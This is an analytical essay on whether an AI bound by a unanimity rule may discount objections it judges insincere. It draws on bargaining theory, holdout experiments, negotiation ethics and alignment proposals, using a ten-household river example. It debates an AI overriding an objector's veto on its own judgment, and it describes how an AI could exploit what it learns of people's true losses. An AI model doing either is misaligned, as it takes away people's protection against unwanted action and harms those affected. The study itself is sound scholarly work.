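# Whether an AI should discount objections it judges insincere

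## Unanimity rules, objections and what makes an objection insincere

Under a unanimity rule, an action goes ahead only if no affected person objects. If anyone objects, things continue as they would have without the action. Some partnerships and treaty organisations make decisions this way. Writers on AI safety have taken up the idea as a way to limit what a very capable AI system may do to people who never agreed to it.

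A unanimity rule gives everyone a veto, so a person who barely minds an action can claim to mind it terribly and block it until the others offer something in return. Taking every objection at face value rewards this tactic, but an AI that tries to judge sincerity will sometimes dismiss a sincere objection. This raises the question of whether an AI may discount an objection, giving it less weight or none, because it judges the objection insincere.

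### What the rule protects

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, traces the ideal of government by consent from John Locke through the nineteenth century to the economists Knut Wicksell, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. The modern economic case for unanimity comes from Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They describe an oil pool under land with many owners, where each owner's drilling leaves less for the rest. An owner with modern equipment would welcome a joint limit on drilling. But if a simple majority sets the quotas, it may choose ones that do not suit him. He then bears a cost imposed by others, which is the problem the joint limit was meant to solve. Only a rule that requires his consent protects him from this.

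Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Buchanan and Tullock define "better off" and "worse off" by people's own preferences, as revealed by their behaviour. Under that definition, unanimous agreement is the only sure test of a Pareto improvement. The test is attractive because nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

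Few actions help everyone directly, so a unanimity rule would block nearly everything without side payments, which some people pay others to secure their agreement. Buchanan and Tullock use the stock example of a smoking factory chimney. If the smoke really costs the neighbours more than cleaning it up would, there is some scheme everyone could accept, such as taxing the neighbours to cover the factory's expense.

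They thought a sensible person would accept a rule weaker than unanimity for many matters, because getting everyone to agree takes time and effort, and more of both as the group grows. *The Costs of Decision-Making* adds that some of this time and effort is needed because people conceal what they really want in order to get a larger share.

### Why someone would bind an AI with it

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical powerful AI that always carries out whichever option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 51% of people would slightly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI would then do so. In ordinary politics, such a lukewarm majority would drop the plan because pursuing it could mean civil war, but with the AI on its side, the majority runs no such risk. Giving each person a veto would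 block the plan.

The idea that nobody should be sacrificed for the convenience of others also has a basis in philosophy. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) builds a decision procedure for AI agents on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is permissible if principles that no one could reasonably reject would justify it. The procedure compares one person's reasons with another's and ignores how many people are on each side. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), a proposal in the same tradition, recommends fair agreement as a way to avoid domination, in which one party imposes its view on the rest. Contractualism still falls short of a unanimity rule, because it requires someone to judge which rejections are unreasonable and lets an agent override those.

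A second motive for a unanimity rule is that an AI has no settled list of human values to consult. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), there is effectively no overlap among everyone's specific preferences, and the values everyone does share, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to guide an AI's decisions. An AI that asks the people affected, and stops when one of them refuses, doesn't need such a list. It also needs less agreement than it might seem, because people with quite different values can still accept the same bargain.

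The early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky built a similar caution into a much more ambitious scheme. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very advanced AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as those wishes agree. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,'" and listen carefully for "no", so that preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. No individual has a veto under this scheme, and a strong preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%. A unanimity rule favours "no" more heavily, because a single objection is enough to block a proposal.

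Unanimity rules favour the status quo, which may be bad. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, the researcher known as Davidad accepts an obligation to propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". His baseline for penalising an AI's interference is a world in which no powerful AI acts. If a veto succeeds, people continue to suffer whatever they would suffer in that world.

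Cederborg argues that in a large enough group, anything a powerful AI does, even doing nothing, will make things worse for someone, so no Pareto improvements exist. A comment under Davidad's list gives the example of a person who believes heretics deserve torment and so thinks easing a heretic's pain makes the world worse. Rae had reached a similar conclusion about human politics, that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible.

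This argument looks decisive against a worldwide veto that counts every wish anyone has about anyone else, but it has much less force against a veto held by a small group whose members object to what would happen to themselves. Cederborg's own suggestion, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, makes roughly this distinction. The AI would count a preference about some person, Steve, only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. A household's objection to losing its own land would still count under such a rule.

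### Ten households and a river

Suppose an AI manages the water in a valley and may divert the river only if all ten households agree. Nine would gain 10 each, measured on a common scale. The tenth objects and says it would lose 200.

Two quite different households could make the same objection in the same words. A modest household would lose 20, and hopes its neighbours will pay it nearly all of the 90 they stand to gain to drop the objection. A grave household really would lose 200. Diverting the river is worth 90 − 20 = +70 to the valley as a whole in the modest case and 90 − 200 = −110 in the grave one.

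If the tenth household's loss is modest, the other nine can each pay it 3. It then receives 27, loses 20 and ends up 7 ahead, while each of the others gains 10, pays 3 and also ends up 7 ahead. Any total payment between 20 and 90 would leave everyone better off, but at 89 the tenth household gains 69 and the other nine share 1. A strategic holdout is someone who would accept modest terms but refuses them to get better ones, in this case a total closer to 90. If the household's loss is grave, the nine cannot afford to cover it, and the river should stay where it is.

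The modest household's bluff works only if its neighbours don't fully believe the figure of 200, because otherwise they wouldn't bother to offer 89. Accepting the 89 shows that the household never stood to lose 200, but by then it has the money.

"Modest" does not mean frivolous, either. The figure of +70 comes from adding up gains and losses across people, which a unanimity rule lets everyone avoid. On the person-by-person comparison that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use, a loss of 20 outweighs any single neighbour's gain of 10, even though there are nine neighbours. An honest household that would lose 20 therefore has a real complaint against an uncompensated diversion, but the compensation of 27 answers that complaint.

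### Four things people call insincerity

An objection is insincere when the objector knowingly misstates whether they mind an action, how much, or why. In everyday talk, people use the word more broadly, for four kinds of conduct that have very different consequences for the river.

| Kind | What the tenth household says | What is true | What it would really lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigned opposition | It opposes the diversion | It does not mind at all | 0 |
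| Inflated intensity | It would lose 200 | It minds, but much less | 20 |
| False reason for a real objection | It would lose 200, because its well would dry up | The well is safe; the family scattered a child's ashes on the bank | 200 |
| Preference adopted in order to bargain | It would lose 200 | It has come to care that much, having set out to because caring raises its price | 200 |

Objectors misstate what is at stake for them only when they feign opposition or inflate its intensity. Intensity is how much an outcome matters to someone, as distinct from which outcome they prefer. An AI that detects either kind of insincerity learns something directly relevant to whether to move the river.

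An objection can rest on a false reason and still reflect a real loss. The household lied about its well, but if an AI dismisses the objection because of the lie, the household will still lose 200. People have ordinary motives for lying about their reasons, such as privacy, and a decision procedure can give them another. The framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admits only reasons that anyone in a similar position could give, and excludes idiosyncratic preferences. Under such a procedure, a household with an unusual but strong attachment to a stretch of riverbank would have an incentive to lie about its well instead.

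People also give false reasons without knowing it. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. Fred's real motive is hatred of Steve, and his explanation is a rationalisation. He believes it, so he is mistaken about himself, not insincere. Yudkowsky would still have an AI set Fred's decision aside because Fred would come to repudiate it, a reason that doesn't depend on whether he is lying.

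The adopted preference is the hardest to classify. The household might plant an orchard on the bank, or let itself grow attached to the view, because it expects someone to want the river moved one day. When someone does, it tells the truth about its loss. In a 2023 note on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky distinguishes people who want to thwart others "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic" from those who only pretend to. The orchard household fits neither group, since its preference began as a tactic and is now genuine. Even a perfect lie detector would not settle whether its neighbours owe such a preference any respect, because that is a question of fairness.

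A household can bargain hard without lying. If it announces that it would lose 20 and will not sign for less than 80, it is a strategic holdout but is being entirely honest.

### Two ways to be wrong

The AI can make two mistakes when a household claims it would lose 200. It can make a false accusation, judging a sincere objection to be insincere. It then diverts the river, the household loses 200, and the valley as a whole ends up 110 worse off than if the river had stayed. Or it can miss a bluff, accepting an insincere objection as sincere. Then either the river stays and the valley forgoes a gain of 70, or the other nine households pay out nearly everything they would have gained.

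*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes a landowner, Taney, who says his land is worth $12,000 to him when several neighbours have sold identical tracts for $10,000. Calabresi and Melamed write that nobody can be sure Taney is "lying or holding out", because he may be sentimentally attached to the land. Compulsory purchase law mostly avoids the question by letting the land be taken at a price set by an outside standard, which pays some owners too much and others too little. This removes the holdout's leverage, but it also removes the owner's veto, which a unanimity rule exists to protect.

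AI systems already face a version of this problem. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. The exercise is meant for requests for risky information, but it also applies to objections. Suppose that in each of 1,000 valleys a tenth household says, in the same words, that it would lose 200, and the AI has nothing else to go on. It would then have to act the same way in every valley. Going ahead would override every grave household among them, while always stopping would let every bluffer keep an effective veto.

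The dispute is whether the AI may act on its own view of which kind of household it faces. Those who would allow it can argue that the nine neighbours lose something real each time a bluff succeeds. If the AI has good evidence that the household is modest and still defers, it lets one family extract concessions from the valley with a claim the AI has reason to think false. Those who would forbid it can reply that people impose a unanimity rule on an AI largely because they do not trust its judgement of what matters to them. Letting it decide which refusals are real would mean relying on that judgement again, just when someone is telling it to stop. Yudkowsky held that between human beings, when Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are unreliable at working out what others would want and too ready to meddle in other people's lives for their own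 good. He did not extend the rule to very powerful machines. In his view, a genie that warned Fred his wish was dangerous, and then granted it because Fred insisted, would not be helping Fred. But that genie would do harm by obeying a request to act, whereas the tenth household is asking the AI to leave the river alone.

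## Why a veto rewards exaggerated objections

The tenth household's bluff works only if somebody can still offer it more. Suppose that before anyone speaks, the AI commits itself to a single proposal. If the tenth household accepts, the AI will divert the river and pay it 27. If the household objects, the AI will leave the river alone for good. A household with a modest loss comes out ahead by accepting and gets nothing by objecting. It has no reason to claim a loss of 200, because the claim can't raise the payment. A household with a grave loss would still object, and its objection would be sincere.

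People gain from feigning opposition only when an objection can bring them something better, such as a larger payment, an amended plan or a favour on a later decision. They also gain by exaggerating if the AI asks about their losses first and bases a "final" offer on the answers, even though nobody can bargain afterwards.

### An AI can nearly always concede something

A capable AI would find it hard to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that people believe, because it could instead dig a smaller channel, divert the river only in winter, or pay in some other form. The household can predict that if it turns down 27, the nine neighbours would want the AI to come back with a deal at 40, because they would still gain from it.

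*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models two members who take turns making proposals and can veto each other's. Suppose they accept demanding proposals only because a veto would end real cooperation and leave them passing only empty proposals. If proposers may ask for whatever they like, this threat isn't credible, because the next proposer would do better with a modest request that the other member would accept. The threat is credible if the only choices are the original demand and an empty proposal, or if proposers lose enough by changing the proposal. An AI that can choose among thousands of plans is like the proposer who may ask for anything, so the threat isn't credible in its case.

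In the same model, the least willing member determines how demanding a proposal can be and still pass, however many others oppose it. A member therefore benefits from being mistaken for the least willing one.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina also studied the records of the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where any state with decision-making rights can block a measure. In a sample of 366 proposals, the states adopted 80% of revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. They deferred proposals for new arrangements, or agreed to them without a formal instrument, more often than they recorded a failure to agree. This fits the idea that objections usually lead to delay and revision, but it doesn't show that anyone was bluffing, because sincere objections would have left the same record.

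### Why large groups fail to agree

Bluffing becomes a much bigger problem as the number of people with a veto grows. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a firm that wants to build a polluting plant that any resident can refuse, where only the residents know how badly the pollution would hurt them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They proved that if people's gains and losses are private and independent, the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, everybody knows the project is worthwhile and the group still almost never agrees to it.

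Suppose ten people must all agree to a project that brings in 0.75 per person, or 7.5 in total, which the organiser can use to compensate them. Each person is equally likely to lose 0 or 1, and only that person knows which. The project is worthwhile if at most seven of them would lose 1, which is true about 95% of the time.

Suppose the organiser offers everyone 0.75. Anyone who would lose 1 refuses, so all ten accept only if none would lose anything. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Paying everyone 1 would secure their agreement but cost 10, and the project brings in only 7.5. Paying 1 only to the people who would actually lose 1 would cost 5 on average, leaving 2.5. But once people know this policy, everyone will say they would lose 1.

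Nobody bluffs when the offer is 0.75. Every refusal is sincere, and the project fails because the organiser can't tell whom to pay.

The organiser could do better by announcing that it will drop the project if too many people claim a loss of 1. Someone who would lose nothing then takes a risk by lying, because the lie might stop the project and leave them with no payment. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, analyses a case with the same two possible losses and shows that, to keep the people with no loss honest, the organiser must pay them as much, on average, as they could get by claiming a loss. When losses are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each person who would really lose 1 uses up 2 from the budget.

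With 0.75 per person to spend, the organiser can therefore afford the project only if, on average, no more than 37.5% of people would lose 1 when it goes ahead. Across the whole population, half would. In a group of ten, the share often falls well below half by chance, and the best possible scheme lets the project go ahead about 49% of the time. In a group of a hundred, the share rarely falls that far, and the best scheme lets the project go ahead less than 2% of the time, although it is then almost certain to be worthwhile. An organiser who could see people's true losses would not have this problem, which is why judging sincerity is so tempting.

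Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains the effect of group size. In a large group, one false report barely changes the chance of a deal, but a person gives up as much by telling the truth as in a small one. Whether people overstate or understate the harm depends on who holds the right. If each resident may forbid pollution, residents overstate how much they hate it to get more compensation. If the firm may pollute freely, the residents have to pay it to stop, and each understates the harm to leave the bill to the others. Neeman shows that dividing the right, so that residents can cap pollution but not forbid it, can make an efficient and honest agreement possible by weakening each resident's veto.

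The pessimistic result doesn't depend on the organiser knowing the odds. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, studies a profit-seeking firm that plans for the worst cases. The firm can provide a public good at a cost of 0.5 per person, and each person values the good at either 1 or 0. Even if 90 out of 100 people value it at 1, by his formula the chance that the firm provides it is at most about 0.1%.

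The result depends on people's losses being independent of one another. Pesendorfer shows that it can fail when losses are correlated, as they might be if all ten households draw water from the same stretch of river. Nine households' reports are then evidence about the tenth's loss, and large groups can reach efficient agreements. But his scheme pays people who report a high loss only when everybody reports one. Somebody with no loss thinks this very unlikely and isn't tempted to lie. Somebody with a real loss also usually gets nothing, but has a small chance of a very large payment. People might accept that gamble before they know what the others have reported, but a household that could still refuse afterwards would do so. The neighbours' reports also wouldn't reveal much about a loss as personal as the riverbank where a family scattered a child's ashes.

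### Holding out without lying

People can also hold out when everyone knows exactly what everyone else stands to lose. Miceli and Segerson (2006), in *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings*, describe a developer who needs two adjoining parcels of land. Suppose each parcel is worth 90 to its owner and 60 on the market. Together they are worth 300 to the developer if he buys both now, or 270 if he has to wait for either. Whoever is at the bargaining table splits the gains equally. The model then gives these results:

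| What the owners do | Price for one owner | Price for the other | Left for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell now | 130 | 130 | 40 |
| Both wait | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| One sells now, the other waits | 105 | 150 | 15 |

If one owner sells now, the other gets 150 by waiting instead of 130, because the developer has already paid for a parcel that is of little use on its own. The first owner foresees this and waits as well, to get 120 instead of 105. So both wait, and they and the developer end up worse off than if both had sold at once. If waiting cost the developer more than 70 instead of 30, both owners would sell immediately. An owner with the only parcel the developer needs would never wait, because delay would shrink the gain the two share.

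Whether or not this is fair bargaining, neither owner has lied, so detecting lies would not prevent the delay.

The threat of a forced sale removes the owners' reason to wait, but it can also push the price below what the land is worth to them. In the model, if a court would award the market price of 60 and going to court would cost the developer 15 per parcel, both owners settle for 80, which is 10 less than the land is worth to each of them.

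When people's losses are private, a "no" vote can work as a bluff. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) studies a proposer who has a total of 1 to share and needs two other people to agree. Suppose the status quo is worth either 0.1 or 0.4 to each of them, with equal chance, and only that person knows which. If the first offer fails, the proposer may get to make a second and final one. People vote honestly on the final offer, accepting anything at least as good as the status quo.

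A voter can, however, gain by refusing the first offer. Suppose that one voter is sure to accept, and that the other, an easy-going voter for whom the status quo is worth 0.1, is offered 0.1. If he refuses, the proposer assumes he is a tough voter and offers him 0.4 next time. To make up for this, she offers the other voter only 0.1, which that voter will accept half the time. The easy-going voter can therefore expect an average of 0.25 from refusing if a second offer follows. Piazolo and Vanberg's formula implies that he will accept the first offer only if it is at least 0.25 when a second offer is certain, or 0.175 when the chance of one is even. A voter therefore has more to gain from refusing an AI's first proposal when the AI is more likely to return with a better one.

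Under majority rule, someone who refuses an offer can end up with nothing, because the proposer can buy the other person's vote instead. When there is a 50% chance of a second offer, unanimous bargaining in this example breaks down 37.5% of the time, even though there is always enough money to satisfy everyone. Majority bargaining never breaks down, but it can leave somebody worse off than before.

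### What happens in experiments

When Piazolo and Vanberg ran this game in a laboratory, people under unanimity did use refusals as signals, and they reached fewer agreements than people under majority rule. Behaviour under majority rule matched the theory less well. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, which reports another bargaining experiment, found that individuals were more likely to reject an offer when everyone had to agree. Their 2014 paper, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, varied the size of the group. Proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, and unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups.

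Delay can be worthwhile when a group might have more to share if it waits. Majority rule can lead such a group to settle too early, and the experiment in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) supported the prediction that unanimity is more efficient when this happens.

In *Who's Holding Out?* (2017), Winn and McCarter tested whether sellers are to blame when land deals fail. They recruited 150 students to play buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed two parcels. Each parcel was worth 50 to 100 points to its seller, and the pair was worth 100 to 250 points to the buyer. Everyone knew these ranges but not anyone else's actual value. The buyer could make offers for up to five rounds, and the sellers could only accept or refuse. Each round that ended without a deal reduced everyone's earnings by 5%. The students earned about $16 each from their decisions.

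Without forced sales, the groups lost 18.8% of the surplus they could have earned. Much of this loss came from buyers offering too little, which Winn and McCarter call "buyer holdout". In another version, buyers could force a sale, and the price depended on how much each side spent on a contest that stood in for a court case. Deals came faster, but the groups lost 19.4% because they spent heavily on the contest and some buyers took land that was worth more to its sellers. The loss fell to 10.1% when buyers could instead buy a less valuable substitute from another owner.

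Winn and McCarter's 2016 draft, whose totals differ slightly, has more detail on who held out. Without forced sales or a substitute parcel, sellers refused an offer above what their parcel was worth to them in 22.6% of cases. Among buyers, 60% made a final offer below the one that would have earned them the most, by Winn and McCarter's calculation.

Those two figures probably make the sellers look better than they were. A seller counted as holding out only if she refused a profitable offer, and a buyer who offered very little gave her none to refuse. Winn and McCarter also took their standard for buyers from a one-round version of the game. A buyer with five rounds to play might sensibly start low, although that is a weaker excuse for a low final offer.

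Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to blame objectors automatically. When talks fail, a sincere refusal of a low offer looks just like a bluff. An AI that proposes plans and sets the compensation is in the buyer's position, so if people keep refusing, it should consider whether its offers are too low before concluding that the objectors are insincere.

In a third of the negotiations where the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, the sellers sold it anyway. Winn and McCarter think they probably wanted to avoid the cost of further delay. Making refusal expensive can therefore pressure sincere objectors, as well as bluffers, into giving in.

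In the earlier experiments that Winn and McCarter review, sellers tended to hold out for more than their land was worth, and they usually profited from it. In one study, even nonbinding requests raised the offers sellers received, so an AI can't prevent exaggeration merely by making its offer final after hearing everyone's claims. Most negotiations with several rounds still ended in a deal, and on average 8.7% failed. But in most of these studies the sellers could earn money only by getting a high price, so the results are weak evidence about people who could keep something they valued.

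In an experiment where the buyer needed any two of three parcels, so that sellers had to compete, all 64 groups reached a deal. An AI with a second workable plan might likewise face fewer bluffs, unless the people affected by that plan also have a veto.

Forced sales have also caused problems outside the laboratory. Winn and McCarter cite *Kelo v. New London*, the 2005 case in which the US Supreme Court let a city take seven families' homes for a private development. The developers never raised the money, and the land was still empty in 2014. Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, found that in urban renewal projects the owners of expensive properties received more than the market price and the owners of cheap ones received less, which she attributed to the costs of going to court. One alternative is to tax owners on the price they declare, but DeSantis, McCarter and Winn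 (2022), in *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain*, found that the effects of this tax were either statistically insignificant or short-lived.

Winn and McCarter could identify the bluffs because they had assigned the sellers' values themselves. This also limits what their experiment can show about real objections. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (Winn, McCarter and DeSantis, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a hotel developer who needs 20 properties. Nineteen owners accept her offers, but the last refuses to leave his childhood home. The students in the experiment had no such attachment to their parcels. They couldn't explain why they were refusing, and they never bargained with the same people again, so they couldn't build a reputation or trade favours. Each deal had only two sellers, so the experiment also couldn't test what happens in large groups.

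The stakes were also tiny. In the version without forced sales or a substitute, sellers who held out turned down offers that averaged about 8 points, or roughly $2, above their land's value. Larger stakes would make a successful bluff more rewarding and a failed one more costly, so it isn't clear whether people would bluff more or less often. An AI should not take 22.6% as an estimate of the share of households in a valley that are bluffing.

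## Is exaggerating an objection dishonest or fair bargaining?

An AI that could spot every bluff in the valley would still have to decide what to do about each one. It has good grounds to correct a household's claimed loss of 200 if the household is lying to people who rely on its word, but it may have no right to do so if the household is only bargaining hard over something it owns.

### A false report or a use of power

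People who favour correction can treat an objection as testimony, a report on which others rely:

1. The AI asks households what they would lose so that it can find a plan they can all accept.
2. It can find one only if they answer honestly, and they know this.
3. Someone who knowingly gives a false answer has no right to have others act on it.
4. So an AI that replaces the false answer with a true one wrongs nobody.

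Their opponents can treat an objection as the use of a power:

1. The unanimity rule gives each household the power to keep the river where it is.
2. Whoever holds this power may use it for any reason or none, and may name any price for not using it.
3. A refusal is an act, so it can't be true or false.
4. So an AI that gives a refusal less weight because of the motive behind it takes away something that belongs to the household.

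A household that answers "No, we would lose 200" is both refusing and reporting a loss, and each argument is right about one of these acts. The testimony argument supports correcting 200 to 20, but not moving the river without compensation. The power argument shows that the household needn't give a figure, but not that it may give a false one. Similarly, a homeowner may refuse to sell her house, but if she sells it, she may not lie about rot in the roof.

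Some powers also come with duties. A trustee can block the sale of a family's property, but only for the family's benefit, and a court can demand reasons. The power argument works only if the household holds its veto as an owner would, which depends on what the veto is for.

### Bluffing as part of the game

Business ethicists have argued for decades about a similar tactic, in which a negotiator misstates the worst terms they would accept. Carr (1968), in *Is Bluffing in Business Ethical?*, compared business to poker, where people don't think worse of a player's character for bluffing. Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, considers a seller who tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will take for his house, when he would take $80,000. Carson argues that this kind of bluff typically isn't a lie, even though it meets standard definitions of one as a deliberate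 false statement meant to deceive.

The comparison with poker suggests that negotiators consent to bluffs. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, discusses a Kantian objection that nobody can consent to a lie. If Ben gives Ann permission to lie to him about whether it is raining, he won't trust what she says about the rain, so she can't deceive him. Strudler replies that Ben could agree to hear one lie within the next five minutes, and Ann could still deceive him because he wouldn't know which statement was false. But Strudler sees no sign that negotiators actually agree to this. Car buyers put up with a dealer's lies as an ugly part of buying a car, but they don't consent to them.

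Strudler therefore defends bluffing in another way, arguing that people can't reasonably complain when a risk turns out badly if they took it knowingly and voluntarily and it was fair to impose it on them. He imagines Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that he doesn't consent to any lies. The others may bluff him anyway, because he knows what poker is and it would be unfair to make them change the game for him. Strudler thinks the risk is usually fair in business too, because both sides need protection. A seller who reveals her lowest price to a buyer who reveals nothing may get only that price. Bluffing lets both sides hint at their limits gradually.

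This defence doesn't cover lies to naive people who don't expect a bluff, or lies about important features of what is for sale. Strudler also accepts that lying can do damage where people have come to trust each other. In *Deception and Mutual Trust* (1995), a reply to his earlier work, Dees and Cramton hold that deception in business negotiations is regrettable even when it concerns only the lowest price a person would accept.

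Strudler's own example shows how easily a bluff can be mistaken for a sincere objection. In Madrid, he asked a taxi driver to move about ten boxes from his hotel, and the driver said there were far too many, although another taxi had carried them from the airport. Strudler believed him, paid the fare on the meter and rented a car, and the driver left cursing him. Strudler realised only near the end that the driver had expected him to haggle. He still thinks the driver did nothing wrong. But if someone who writes about negotiation can miss a bluff like this, the assumption that both sides expect bluffing needs checking in each case. *The Moral Poker Face* makes the same criticism of attempts to extend poker's ethics to everyday life, where people often don't share an understanding that bluffing is part of the game.

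The valley also differs from a poker table in that poker players choose to play, whereas all ten households already live beside the river. The nine who want the river moved could drop the idea, but they would lose the gain, so it is hard to say that they volunteered to be lied to.

### What lawyers may say

The American legal profession's rules include a version of the poker defence. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others* forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to third parties. A comment on the rule says that estimates of price or value, and statements about what settlement a client would accept, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact under the accepted conventions of negotiation. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* does not allow specific false claims that somebody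 could verify, such as a wrong cost figure.

Lawyers have less freedom in front of a judge. According to the law firm CMM LLP, the American Bar Association's ethics committee considers lying to a judge never acceptable. If a judge asks about the limits of a lawyer's authority to settle, the lawyer may decline to answer but may not answer falsely.

Suppose the tenth household would lose 20, would sign for 27 and has a perfectly safe well. Its lawyer would then face roughly these limits:

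| False statement by the lawyer | To the neighbours | To a judge |
|---|---|---|
| "My clients won't sign for less than 80" | Ordinarily allowed | Forbidden |
| "They value the river at 200" | Ordinarily allowed | Forbidden |
| "The diversion would dry up their well" | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The limits on what lawyers may say in negotiation don't match what an AI most needs to know. Lawyers may inflate a value, which could mislead an AI about whether to move the river. They may not lie about the well, although a household with a real loss might tell that lie.

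The rule is also weak evidence about morality, because it sets out what a professional body will punish and applies to people who negotiate for a living. *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* criticizes the comment for not explaining what the accepted conventions are, where to find them or whether both sides must share them. A household that has never bargained with an AI can't rely on any settled convention for doing so.

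### When one side is an AI

The difference between an opponent and a judge matters because the AI in the valley may be both. It proposes terms that the nine neighbours want, and it would also decide whether to believe the tenth household's answer. The AI asks "What would you lose?" as a judge would, but the household might take the question as an opening move in a negotiation.

*Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (Dees and Cramton, 1991) argues that moral obligations rest on trust that others will follow the same rules, and weaken when people have no grounds for that trust. By this reasoning, the household would owe more candour to an AI known never to bluff than to a car dealer.

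But an AI can take advantage of people without lying to them. If the household admits that it would lose only 20, the AI can offer 21 and leave the neighbours with 69 without saying anything false. Strudler fears that one side will exploit its knowledge of the other's lowest price, and an honest negotiator can do that too. To answer safely, the household needs to know how the AI will use the answer. For example, under a binding promise to share the gains equally, a household that would lose 20 would receive 27.

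An AI that can read people's real losses has an even greater advantage. The bargaining is no longer like poker, because one player can see everyone's cards. The household can't protect itself by bluffing, and it may not realise this. The AI has little reason to complain of being deceived, although the neighbours do if they believed the bluff. If the AI uses what it knows to offer 21, the household was right to try to hide its loss. If the AI offers 27 anyway, a household that keeps claiming 200 is trying to get more of its neighbours' gains rather than defending itself.

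An AI can fairly expect honest answers only if it has given up the chance to exploit them. It should also let people decline to answer, as lawyers may before a judge. Someone who says "No, and we would rather not say why" has refused without lying. If the AI treats that answer as a sign of bluffing, people who want to keep their reasons private will have a motive to make up other ones.

### The defence of strategic voting

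A veto is also a kind of vote, and some political theorists defend tactical voting. In the 2000 US presidential election, some people who preferred Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) calls this sincere manipulation, because these voters wanted Gore to win once Nader had no real chance. It compares their choice to buying beer when you can't afford champagne.

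In their terms, manipulation is insincere when people vote for one option to bring about another. They imagine four voters and a rule that keeps the status quo unless another option gets more votes than every other option. Option Z is about to win with two votes, while option Y and the status quo have one each. The voter who wants the status quo switches to Y. This creates a tie between Y and Z, so the status quo survives.

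Dowding and van Hees prove that under some rules, nobody needs this second trick, because any group that could gain by voting tactically could also gain by voting for an outcome it really wants to bring about. Their result covers rules that keep the status quo unless some fixed number of voters rank another option first. A unanimity rule is one of these, since it requires all voters to do so.

Suppose the ten households can leave the river alone, divert it and pay the tenth household 27, or divert it and pay 80. The tenth household likes the payment of 80 best, so its vote for that option is sincere. Its neighbours would rather pay 27, but they prefer paying 80 to having no diversion. If they vote for 80 to secure the diversion, they are voting tactically.

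So this defence covers a strategic holdout, but it gives much less support to the claim of a 200 loss, which is a false statement meant to change how other people vote. Dowding and van Hees discuss voters who lie about whom they support. They regard such deceit as a general problem of social life, and welcome the incentive it gives people to learn more about each other's preferences. Even if that incentive may be a reason to tolerate the lie, it gives no one a reason to believe it.

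They also give a very pure version of the power argument. They write that nobody can put conditions on how people use their one vote, and that voters may spoil the ballot or support the candidate they like least. This is less convincing for a veto, because a single veto can always decide the result, while a single vote in a large election almost never does.

Critics of tactical voting object that it wastes effort, because people have to find out what everyone else wants. Dowding and van Hees answer that citizens ought to know this anyway. But under a unanimity rule, bluffing can also block worthwhile projects, as it did in the large groups that Mailath and Postlewaite studied. Dowding and van Hees accept that the losses from manipulation may be very large in some cases. Critics also complain that tactical voting favours the well informed, and Dowding and van Hees reply that the real problem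 is unequal information. An AI could reduce that inequality by explaining the rules and the likely results to everyone, or make it far worse by working out what everybody wants and telling only one side.

### Should bargaining strength pay?

A bargain can be unfair even if nobody lies. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all. He thinks people accept principles of justice so that they can settle their claims without force and cunning.

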